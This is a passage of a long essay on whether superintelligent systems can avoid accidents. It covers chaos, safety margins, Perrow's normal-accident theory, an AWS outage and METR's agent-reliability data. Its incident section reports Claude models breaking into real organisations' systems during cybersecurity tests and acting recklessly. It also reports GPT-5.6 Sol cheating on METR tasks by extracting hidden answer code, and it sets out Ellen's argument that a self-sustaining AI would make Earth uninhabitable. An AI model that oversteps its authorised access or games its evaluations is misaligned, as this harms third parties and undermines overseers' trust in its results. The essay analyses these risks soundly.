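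But another participant in these discussions pointed out that steering has to continue for as long as the system runs. If the camera fails for just four bounces, the error reaches 6 cm and the ball is lost. Steering therefore avoids the need for an impossible forecast but requires a controller that must not stop, and the controller can have accidents too. A system designed to settle down without control is safer.

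### A robot arm and a hurricane

Engineers can often design machines to prevent chaotic motion, so that nobody has to forecast it. A double pendulum, which is two rods joined end to end and hung from a pivot, is a standard example of chaos when it swings freely. A robot arm with two joints has the same basic shape, but its motors hold each joint at a chosen angle, and brakes can lock the joints if the power fails. Suppose each correction by the motors halves the error in the arm's position, while vibration adds up to a tenth of a millimetre between corrections. The error then settles at no more than two tenths of a millimetre, however long the arm runs.

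Knowing about chaos can help an engineer choose such a design. *Applications of Chaos* (2024) describes engineers using this knowledge to rule out solutions that can't work before spending time and money on them. A superintelligent system should be very good at spotting plans that depend on an impossible forecast.

Nobody can put brakes on the weather, though, and it may be even less predictable than the pinball. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, describes an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz made in 1969. Suppose that observations are perfect and that a computer model, which divides the atmosphere into boxes, can forecast storms seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model include smaller features, such as individual clouds, but errors in smaller features grow faster. If they grow twice as fast, the improvement adds only half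 of seven days. The next halving adds a quarter of seven days, and so on:

7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days.

Even a weather model with infinitely small boxes could not forecast past two weeks. In the pinball example, by contrast, a more precise launch always makes another bounce predictable, until quantum effects intervene. Palmer says that nobody has proved that the equations of fluid flow have this limit. But Selz and Craig also report in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that simulations point to a limit of about two weeks.

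A superintelligent system might instead be able to steer the weather. *Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) proposes using chaos to do this, since a system that amplifies small errors should also amplify small, well-timed pushes. In experiments with Aurora, a deep-learning model of the atmosphere, small pushes several days in advance moved a hurricane's track away from a major city and weakened a severe cold spell. In much simpler models, steering took less than 2% of the system's energy for most of the run.

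All of this was done on computers, and the experiments with Aurora call for particular caution. Palmer describes an earlier test in which Selz and Craig made the initial errors in a forecast a thousand times smaller. The small errors grew rapidly in physics-based models, as they should, but not in Pangu, the AI model they tested. If Aurora has the same weakness, it is a poor guide to what a small nudge would do in the real atmosphere. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that anyone controlling the weather would have to adjust their inputs every day as new uncertainties grew. Unlike an ordinary storm, one that people had steered away from one city and into another would be a technical accident.

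Designers, however, mostly need dams and power lines to survive the weather, and this requires statistics more than forecasts. The 2021 freeze in Texas left 4.5 million customers without electricity and killed 210 people. According to Huang and colleagues, it was the fifth such freeze in about 70 years, although people at first called it unprecedented, and the damage was largely due to equipment that nobody had prepared for the cold. They also report that more than 550 American dams failed between 2000 and 2023 in rainfall of a kind that comes every five to ten years. Better maintenance and design would have prevented many of the failures, even though nobody could have predicted the dates of these events years ahead.

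Statistical prediction has limits too. Engineers often build regional flood defences for the 100-year flood, which has a 1% chance of arriving in any given year. Such a defence has about a 40% chance of facing a larger flood within 50 years. Reducing that to 1% means building for the 5,000-year flood, but measurements don't go back that far. A better scientist could extract more from the existing records, but a changing climate makes old records a worse guide. Designers can therefore make failure unlikely, with some doubt about how unlikely, which may be enough to bound the total risk but not to make accidents impossible.

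People are another part of the environment that designers can't redesign. AI Impacts argues that where a brain behaves chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. It accepts that much human behaviour is still predictable, and how far chaos in the brain affects behaviour is an open question. A safety engineer would usually assume that an operator will someday press the wrong button, and build the machine so that this causes no harm.

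### What nobody has measured and what nobody has discovered

Some events are hard to predict for reasons other than chaos. Earthquakes are an example. AI Impacts thinks that chaos in the slow movement of the Earth's mantle would take at least 100,000 years to spoil a forecast. A bigger obstacle is that nobody can easily measure what is happening inside a fault. Rocks also break very quickly compared with the movements that put stress on them. A superintelligent system could make progress on the missing measurements by designing better instruments or getting more out of the data it has.

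In *Chaos Theory in Ecology*, Van Nostrand interviews the ecologist Stephen Munch and describes how ecologists use past observations of known variables in place of current observations of unknown ones. If the number of fish in a lake depends on plankton that nobody counted, for example, earlier fish counts still contain some information about the plankton, so forecasts can reach further ahead than today's fish count alone would allow. Food webs with many species are probably chaotic, so this method extends forecasts without removing the limit on how far ahead they can reach.

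Undiscovered physical effects are a harder problem. Heninger and Johnson say that people should trust a theory only in the conditions where they have tested it. A designer who calculates the consequences of every known effect can still have an accident caused by an unknown one. Two cases from the early nuclear age show what a safety margin can do about this.

In 1944, the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, began to lose power within hours of starting up. Xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing far more neutrons than the designers had allowed for. The reactor could still work because DuPont's engineers had built about a third more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. They hadn't added the channels with xenon in mind, but extra fuel makes up for lost neutrons whatever is absorbing them.

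Ten years later, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing to the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. The test area's safety margin was too small for an explosion two and a half times as large as planned.

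A safety margin can protect against an undiscovered cause if it affects a quantity the designer thought to protect and the effect isn't too large. A tank built for 20 bar is safe at 15 bar whether a fire or an unknown chemical reaction raises the pressure, but it isn't safe against an unknown reaction that dissolves the steel. A superintelligent system could add larger margins in more places, but it would have to choose those places using the theories it has.

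A superintelligent system could also stay within conditions that already occur safely in nature. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider, they pointed out that cosmic rays had been producing higher-energy collisions on Earth and other astronomical bodies for billions of years without disaster. This argument covers even undiscovered effects, because they would have occurred in the natural collisions too. But it is least likely to apply to the things people most want from a superintelligent system, such as new materials and new organisms, which may have no natural precedent. A system therefore cannot rule out accidents from causes outside its theories, but it can make them less likely by being cautious about anything new.

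### Side effects that a self-sustaining system cannot correct

Remmelt Ellen, drawing on the work of the systems theorist Forrest Landry, takes the argument from physical complexity much further. He considers an AI that no longer needs people, because it mines, manufactures and repairs everything it runs on. In his view such a system would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals its designers gave it. He relies on four main premises:

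1. A self-sustaining system is a changing population of parts. Old parts wear out, new ones are never perfect copies, and the system keeps learning new code.
2. These parts affect their surroundings in far more ways than the system can detect, model and correct.
3. Side effects that help parts to last or multiply become more common, as in natural selection, even if nobody intended them.
4. Machines need different conditions from people. Making computer chips takes extreme heat and toxic chemicals, and finished chips can run without air or water.

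If all four hold, the surroundings gradually change towards conditions that suit the machines. Landry estimates that this would cause extinction across the ecosystem in less than 500 years.

One critic objected to the emphasis on imperfect copies, arguing that a capable AI with good goals could be left to make sure its successors share them. Ellen asked how anyone knows that this error correction would be good enough. As with the billion-year storage calculation, the critic's case is stronger than Ellen's for stored code but weaker for whatever the system learns later.

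Another critic raised a more basic objection to the claim about uncontrolled side effects, arguing that whether a mind can manage its own effects depends on the mind and the world it lives in. The critic said it is easy to imagine simple worlds where a mind could do this, so Ellen needs to show what makes the real world different. Ellen replied that control works through a limited number of sensors and actions, whereas selection works through every physical effect of the system's parts. He added that the share of these effects a system can control shrinks as the system grows more complex.

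The same critic doubted that selection must overcome every restraint. Hindus in India have refrained from eating cows for thousands of years, though the meat would be useful, and a machine civilisation might keep a similar rule about the Earth. It could also use many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Ellen answered that a few thousand years is short in evolutionary terms, that cows and people need nearly the same environment, and that practically every machine would have to obey the rule. Ellen accepts that redundant safeguards work in aircraft, where engineers know what to protect against, but doesn't expect them to keep working in a system that constantly reorganises itself.

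The critic suggested that machines could avoid the conflict over living conditions by using the rest of the solar system or forming a partnership with living things. Ellen thinks some machines would leave and others would stay, because no central authority decides for all of them. The ones that stayed would be enough to cause the harm.

Ellen is surely right that no system could trace all of its side effects, but a controller can correct an effect without tracing it. A submarine's crew can't account for every source of carbon dioxide on board, but they can measure the level in the air and remove the excess. Ellen replies to this kind of point that temperature and pressure are easy to monitor, but that people also depend on countless other conditions. That is a fair warning, since monitoring, like safety margins, protects only the quantities that somebody thought of. But it doesn't show that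 a harmful change must go unnoticed until it is too late to reverse.

Selection would also have little effect if every factory built parts from checked designs and nothing copied itself without permission, because a part that happened to favour its own survival would have few ways to spread. Ellen would say that learned code will find ways around such rules. One reader of the exchange thought Ellen had mostly asserted, rather than proved, that evolution would overwhelm control. Ellen put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the system can stay safe, saying they must show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the system to model.

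That is a reasonable demand to make of people who want to build such a system, given the stakes. But it does not show that safety is impossible, because nobody has proved the opposite either. The argument also applies only to machines that can make and maintain all their own parts. It does not cover a superintelligent system that still depended on people for its chips, and people could stop supplying them if they saw the surroundings begin to change.

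## The case that complex systems have accidents however carefully they are run

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents even if engineers understand every part and careful, competent people run them. The danger comes from the way the parts affect each other. The argument doesn't depend on chaos, undiscovered physics or machines that reproduce.

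Perrow judged systems by two properties, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. This complexity tends to be high when parts share a power supply or a cooling loop, or when one part does several jobs. In a tightly coupled system, one part's failure reaches others before anyone can intervene. The process can't pause halfway and has little slack in time or materials.

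| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Simple interactions | Assembly line | Dam |
| Complex interactions | University | Nuclear power station |

Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear power station, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before the operators understand what is happening. He called this a normal accident because it results from the way the system is built, not because it happens often. A university is also complex, but its departments are loosely coupled, so a muddle in one can last all term without bringing down another. Trouble at a dam does spread quickly, but engineers know most of the ways it can start.

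His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but workers had left their valves closed after maintenance. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped through the valve, while another instrument led the operators to believe that the system had too much water. They cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

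Perrow thought that better management couldn't solve this problem, because the two properties call for opposite kinds of organisation. Tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so operators need central control and drilled responses. But complexity produces situations that no drill covers, so they also need freedom to investigate and improvise. He concluded that society should make such systems simpler or more loosely coupled, and give up those it can't redesign, including nuclear power.

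### Safeguards that add ways to fail

People usually respond to an accident by adding a safeguard, but a safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. The designers of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit added metal plates inside it late in the project as a safety measure. In 1966, one of the plates came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs that might interact and 161,700 groups of three. Adding ten safeguards raises these numbers to 5,995 and 215,820, so 10% more parts means about 33% more groups of three. Most of these combinations are harmless, and the ten safeguards may well prevent more accidents than they cause. But designers who count only the failures a safeguard prevents will overestimate how much it helps.

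Safeguards can also change how people behave. A worker who knows that a colleague will inspect the same valve may check it less carefully. Managers may use new safety equipment to run the system faster, as when a ship with radar keeps up its speed in fog.

### Organisations that rarely fail

Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, thought that some organisations do much better than Perrow's theory predicts. They studied American air traffic control, the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. Roberts suggested counting how many times an organisation could have had a catastrophe but didn't, and calling it a high-reliability organisation if the count is in the tens of thousands.

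These organisations treat small anomalies as signs of a wider problem, keep checking that their safety barriers work, and practise recovering from errors. Their answer to Perrow's dilemma about control is to follow the normal chain of command in routine work but, in an emergency, to let whoever knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank.

Becoming this reliable takes a lot of practice. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and can learn from small mishaps. The nuclear engineer David Lochbaum has said that almost all serious nuclear accidents involved what was then the newest technology. The first superintelligent system would also be new, and its operators would have no comparable record to learn from.

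In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses in the records, although the absence of an accidental American nuclear explosion during the Cold War had seemed to support the Berkeley researchers.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. The alarm rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired it wrongly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

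In 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. The Air Force kept bombers circling there so that, if contact with the radar was lost, a crew could report whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. Sagan pointed out that if the bomber had hit the base and caused a nuclear explosion, commanders could easily have mistaken it for an attack, so a flight meant to prevent false alarms could have caused one.

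Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. He also found that the military often learned too little from its near misses, because people had reasons to hide them or explain them away. A defender of the Berkeley view can reply that none of these events ended in a nuclear explosion, so some safeguards must have worked.

That ambiguity is partly why critics say nobody can test Perrow's theory. An accident at a complex plant fits the theory, but so does a clean record, because the accident may be still to come. Given the earlier lifetime arithmetic, "inevitable" means little without a rate, and Perrow didn't give one. His theory therefore can't refute a bound on total probability. It is a more serious challenge to a guarantee that covers only catastrophes, because it describes how trivial failures can turn into disasters.

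The sociologist Andrew Hopkins complained that complexity and coupling were too vaguely defined to measure. He also doubted that Three Mile Island fitted the theory. Eighteen months before that accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar reactor in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency water. Engineers who understood the danger had tried to get a warning to other plants, but it never went out.

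The Berkeley view has a similar weakness, since anyone can say that an organisation which has a catastrophe was never highly reliable. But parts of the dispute can be tested. Frederick Wolf compared American oil refineries in 2001 and found that the more complex ones reported more accidental releases of hazardous substances. This supports a weaker version of Perrow's claim, that complexity raises the accident rate, but leaves open whether a better engineer could lower the rate again.

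### What a superintelligent operator would change

Some of Perrow's argument depends on human limits. At Three Mile Island, more than a hundred alarms went off, but the instrument readings were also enough to identify the stuck valve. A supervisor who arrived later worked it out more than two hours into the accident. A superintelligent operator would probably have done so in seconds.

Organisational problems might shrink too. Copies of one system could use the same judgement at every site, which would ease the conflict between central control and local initiative. They would also have no careers to protect by hiding mistakes. (Politics could return if the copies worked for rival companies, or if people still set the deadlines.)

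A more intelligent operator would still face too many possible interactions to check. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts and its operator can check a million groups of parts per second. The operator could check all 166 million groups of three in under three minutes, but checking every group of ten would take about eight billion years. Each group might also behave differently depending on the order and timing of events.

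A good designer wouldn't check combinations one by one, though. If each part can affect only four others, a system of 1,000 parts has 2,000 interacting pairs, and a proof can cover every sequence of events at once. The remaining risk is connections that aren't in the design, such as heat from one part damaging another.

Whether coupling is tight or loose also depends partly on how fast the operator can intervene. An operator that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would have the equivalent of a week to think during a ten-minute emergency. But it loses that advantage if the machines it has to control are just as fast. Distance also limits intervention. Light travels only 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a controller on another continent can't stop a fault that does its damage in that time.

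A superintelligent system could choose simple designs for the things it builds, but its own design would be much harder to simplify. If it resembles today's large neural networks, it will have billions of interacting numbers that no engineer chose, and it may be the most complex part of any plant it runs.

### An outage in which every program followed its instructions

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies, relies heavily on automation. In October 2025, its data centres in Northern Virginia had an outage that lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that manages the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

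Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which works as the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of addresses, known as a plan. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, put these plans into effect. AWS ran them in three separate locations to make the service more resilient. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the last one applied. The failure happened like this:

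1. Enactor A checked its plan, which passed, and then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans. Enactor B took one of them and quickly applied it everywhere.
3. B started a clean-up routine that deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same time A, relying on its earlier check, wrote its old plan over B's new one.
5. B's clean-up deleted A's plan because it was so old. But this was now the plan in use, so DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer led anywhere.

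The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

The earlier calculation for majority voting covered broken parts, but here each program was following its instructions. The race could not have happened with a single Enactor. The extra copies protected the service if one was lost, but they also made this new kind of failure possible.

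Engineers restored the addresses in just over two and a half hours, but by then the failure had spread. The software that manages AWS's physical servers must keep renewing a lease on each one, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. When DynamoDB came back, the software had so many leases to renew that the renewals timed out before it could finish them, and each failure added more work. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers took about three more hours to clear the backlog by slowing the incoming work and restarting some of the machines.

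Next, a backlog of network updates meant that new servers went into service before their connections were ready. Automatic health checks failed on healthy machines, so the system removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded. The extra work overloaded the health checks and set off an automatic failover, which took usable capacity out of service. Engineers fixed this by switching the failover off. The customer support site failed in a similar way. Its designers had prepared for an account system that didn't respond, but the account system instead sent invalid responses that locked customers out.

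AWS was already a prominent user of formal methods. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how AWS engineers write a precise model of a design and have a program search the sequences of events the model allows. In DynamoDB itself, this method had found a flaw that could lose data after a sequence of at least 35 steps and that reviews and tests had missed.

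AWS's account of the outage doesn't mention formal methods, so we have to partly infer why they didn't prevent it. Perhaps nobody had modelled the address software, or perhaps a model treated A's check and A's later write as a single step, with no delay between them. In a model that allowed a delay, a search would easily find a way to break the rule "never delete the plan in use" within about ten steps. The weak point was probably the code or the assumptions that the proof didn't cover, as in the earlier studies of verified software.

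The slow recovery has a clearer explanation. Newcombe and colleagues had warned that their method finds errors of logic but doesn't help with feedback loops that make a system slower and slower under load. The leases failed in this way. Even if the logic for renewing a lease was correct, renewals could still fail when too many leases needed renewing at once.

AWS switched off the address automation worldwide until it could fix the race. It also decided to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, to slow incoming work when queues grow, and to test the recovery procedure that had failed. The limits on capacity and incoming work loosen the coupling, much as Perrow recommended. A superintelligent engineer might well have found the race in advance, since programmers know this type of bug. It is less clear that the engineer would have foreseen the whole chain of failures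 that followed.

### Three bugs in an AI service

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a slower and milder accident in August and September 2025. Users complained of poor answers, which *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes to three overlapping bugs. One bug sent some requests to servers meant for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

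An earlier workaround had been hiding the remaining bug. Engineers added it in December 2024 after noticing that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a different fault. A shortcut for finding the most likely words sometimes gave completely wrong results. Whether this happened could depend on which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on.

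Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip. This variety probably limited the damage, because two of the bugs arose on only one kind. But the symptoms also differed between chips, so the complaints seemed contradictory and didn't point to a single cause. Using different designs can therefore make the remaining faults harder to diagnose.

Anthropic adds that its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A more capable system might compensate even better for faults in its own machinery, which would keep it useful but delay their discovery. In this case engineers had weeks to investigate and could undo each change, so the harm stayed small even though the interactions were complex.

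### Test machines that weren't sealed off

In 2026, several AI developers reported accidents during safety tests. Developers often ask a new model to break into a simulated computer network to learn how dangerous its skills are before they release it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic believed that the test machines had no internet access, and told the models so. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, and neither company had noticed.

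Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes another false belief. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name for one test and thought it matched no real organisation, but a real website had the same name. This would have been harmless on a sealed network, but with the open connection it gave the models a real target that looked like part of the exercise.

Because several developers used the same tester, Irregular, one mistake became a common-cause failure. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet through a misconfiguration at Irregular, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta as another affected developer. The Record noted that Irregular's account does not give the total number of incidents.

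The problem was hard to spot. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of steps. The logs were also full of other suspicious activity, because the purpose of the exercise was to attack things. Irregular usually has only two or three days to complete its tests, which is the kind of production pressure that Perrow and Sagan worried about.

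Still, these accidents only partly fit Perrow's theory. Anthropic lists ordinary precautions that could have prevented them or made them less likely, such as checking every route to the internet before the tests and watching the logs during them. The Berkeley researchers would say a careful organisation does these things.

OpenAI reported a separate case at the UK government's AI Security Institute, where the testers had switched on internet access so that the models could download tools. The testers had named the networks the models were allowed to attack, but hadn't explained how the models could and couldn't use the open internet. OpenAI says the institute regards this as a possible contributing cause.

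The open connection let Claude reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why the models went ahead. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). It revised that view in September because it had relied too much on the models' statements that they believed everything was simulated. It now thinks they also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Anthropic reported a fourth incident as well, which its first search had missed because it overlooked some tests with internet access.

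There were therefore two technical accidents that need different repairs, one in the test network and one in the models, which didn't behave as their developers expected. Unlike a pump, a capable agent trying to finish a task may search for a gap in the safeguards around it until it finds one. Greater capability can therefore make somebody else's mistake more dangerous unless the agent also has the judgement to stop. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened on a properly isolated network. But isolation alone would not have fixed the fault in the models, which was more serious than Anthropic's tests before release had shown.

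## Whether failures become rarer as AI systems grow more capable, and how low a rate testing can show

The engineering position holds only if failures become much rarer as systems become more capable. A guarantee also requires someone to show that this has happened. Nobody can test a superintelligent system yet, but today's AI has improved fast enough to provide some evidence on both points.

The best-known measurements come from METR, a research organisation in Berkeley. It times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps on their own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a 50% time horizon for each model, which is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the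 length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

Most failures in these tests only leave a task undone, so they aren't accidents. But they show how often a system falls short of what people asked for, and how that changes as systems improve.

### A half-life for AI agents

In early 2025, the best model in METR's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, offered a simple explanation for a gap of this size. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps, and one failed step ruins the whole task. Suppose also that the agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human working time. The hazard rate is then constant, and an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

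2^(−t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate p is h × ln p / ln 0.5. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would therefore have a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%, 14 minutes at 99% and 83 seconds at 99.9%. At these high success rates, each tenfold cut in the failure rate shortens the horizon by a factor of about ten.

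The model is fairly encouraging for the engineering position, because the failure rate on short tasks halves whenever the horizon doubles. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would fail about 4% of one-hour tasks. When Ord proposed the model, METR's data showed horizons doubling about every seven months. At that pace, the failure rate on one-hour tasks would fall to one in a billion in about fifteen years, or in a little over eight if horizons doubled every four months. But the 50% horizon would by then be about 79,000 years of human work, so the trend would have to continue far beyond the length of any task METR could set.

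Newer models' time horizons at 80% success are also shorter than a constant hazard rate predicts. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are METR's estimates from February 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard were constant | 80% horizon as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
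| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 33 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

Opus 4.6 failed about one in five tasks that take a person an hour, whereas a constant hazard would give about one in twenty. That is still an improvement on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which failed about half of such tasks a year earlier. But between the two models, the 50% horizon grew about fifteenfold and the 80% horizon only about fourfold. If a model with a 16-hour 50% horizon had the same ratio between the two horizons as Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon would be about 70 minutes, rather than the 5 hours a constant hazard would give.

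These comparisons are rough. METR measured the first two models on an older set of tasks, but when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the newer set, most results stayed within the old margins of error. METR also corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the later estimate for Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons in the newest models may be partly noise, since METR says the two trends are very similar over the whole series, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

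METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counts the runs in which it cheated.

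In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported this update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse where success depends on judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

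### Whether agents fail less as a task goes on

In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a curve that has one more parameter, k. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

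A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for long tasks it is. But if two agents have the same 50% horizon and one has a falling hazard, more of its failures come early, so it does worse on short tasks. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the two models give these results:

| Success rate | Longest task with a constant hazard | Longest task with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
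| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second |

The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, yet it gives 99% horizons about twenty times longer. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish them. It says that measuring them would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

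The falling hazard could also be an illusion. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours, and that no task gets safer as it goes on. The average chance of failing is 25% in the first hour. By the eleventh hour, the agent has failed nearly all the difficult tasks, and the average chance of failing in that hour is below 1% for the tasks still running. Judging by the average alone, the agent would seem to get more reliable the longer it works.

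Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's curves cannot separate these two explanations, however much data they include. Running each task more than once can help. If tasks differ a lot in difficulty, two runs of the same task will tend to succeed or fail together, and how often they agree shows how much of the apparent decline comes from the mix of tasks. For the five frontier models in METR's older data, Zhao found evidence against a constant or falling hazard. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

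Zhao's method relies on assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data, including the assumption that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer one. It is therefore unclear whether an agent that has worked safely for ten hours is safer in the eleventh. Whether a superintelligent system's total risk can stay small forever depends on the same question, because the hazard would have to fall quickly over time.

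### Equal scores can hide different failures

If two agents each complete half their tasks, one might always solve the same half, while the other solves each task half the time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this difference with a consistency score. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its score for that task is (2p − 1)², so the first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so consistency alone doesn't make an agent good. But if designers can recognise the kinds of task a consistent agent fails, they can avoid giving it those tasks.

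Real agents seem to fall between these extremes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR says that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If the runs were independent, the predicted share would be about 60%. Running the same agent several times and taking a vote would therefore not change the result on most of these tasks.

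The horizon is also shorter for a user who needs success every time. In an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao summarises, tasks had to be about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon for four runs in a row to all succeed half the time.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also scores robustness and predictability. Robustness is how much accuracy an agent keeps when its tools malfunction, and predictability is whether the agent is more confident when it is right. The paper's safety measures cover how often an agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on destructive operations, and how serious the violations are. A minor violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The harm score is 1 minus the average of these values.

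This average can hide the violations that matter most. If an agent commits 100 minor violations, its harm score is 0.75. If one of the 100 is instead the deletion of a hospital's records, the score falls only to about 0.74. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that AI agents often fail this way, with most failures harmless and a few catastrophic. A guarantee that covers only catastrophes would need a measure of the worst failures, which appear least often in tests.

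### Errors that change from run to run

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied whether, as AI systems become more capable, their failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion.

They split error into two parts, bias and variance. Suppose the pressure in a tank is 10 bar and someone asks an AI system to estimate it many times. If it always answers 12, it is consistently wrong, and all of its error is bias. If it answers 8 half the time and 12 half the time, it is right on average, and all of its error is variance. The average squared error is 4 in both cases, because

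error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call variance as a share of total error "incoherence". They measured it with versions of this formula suited to multiple-choice answers and software tests, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in situations such as being switched off. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a mathematical procedure that moves step by step towards a minimum.

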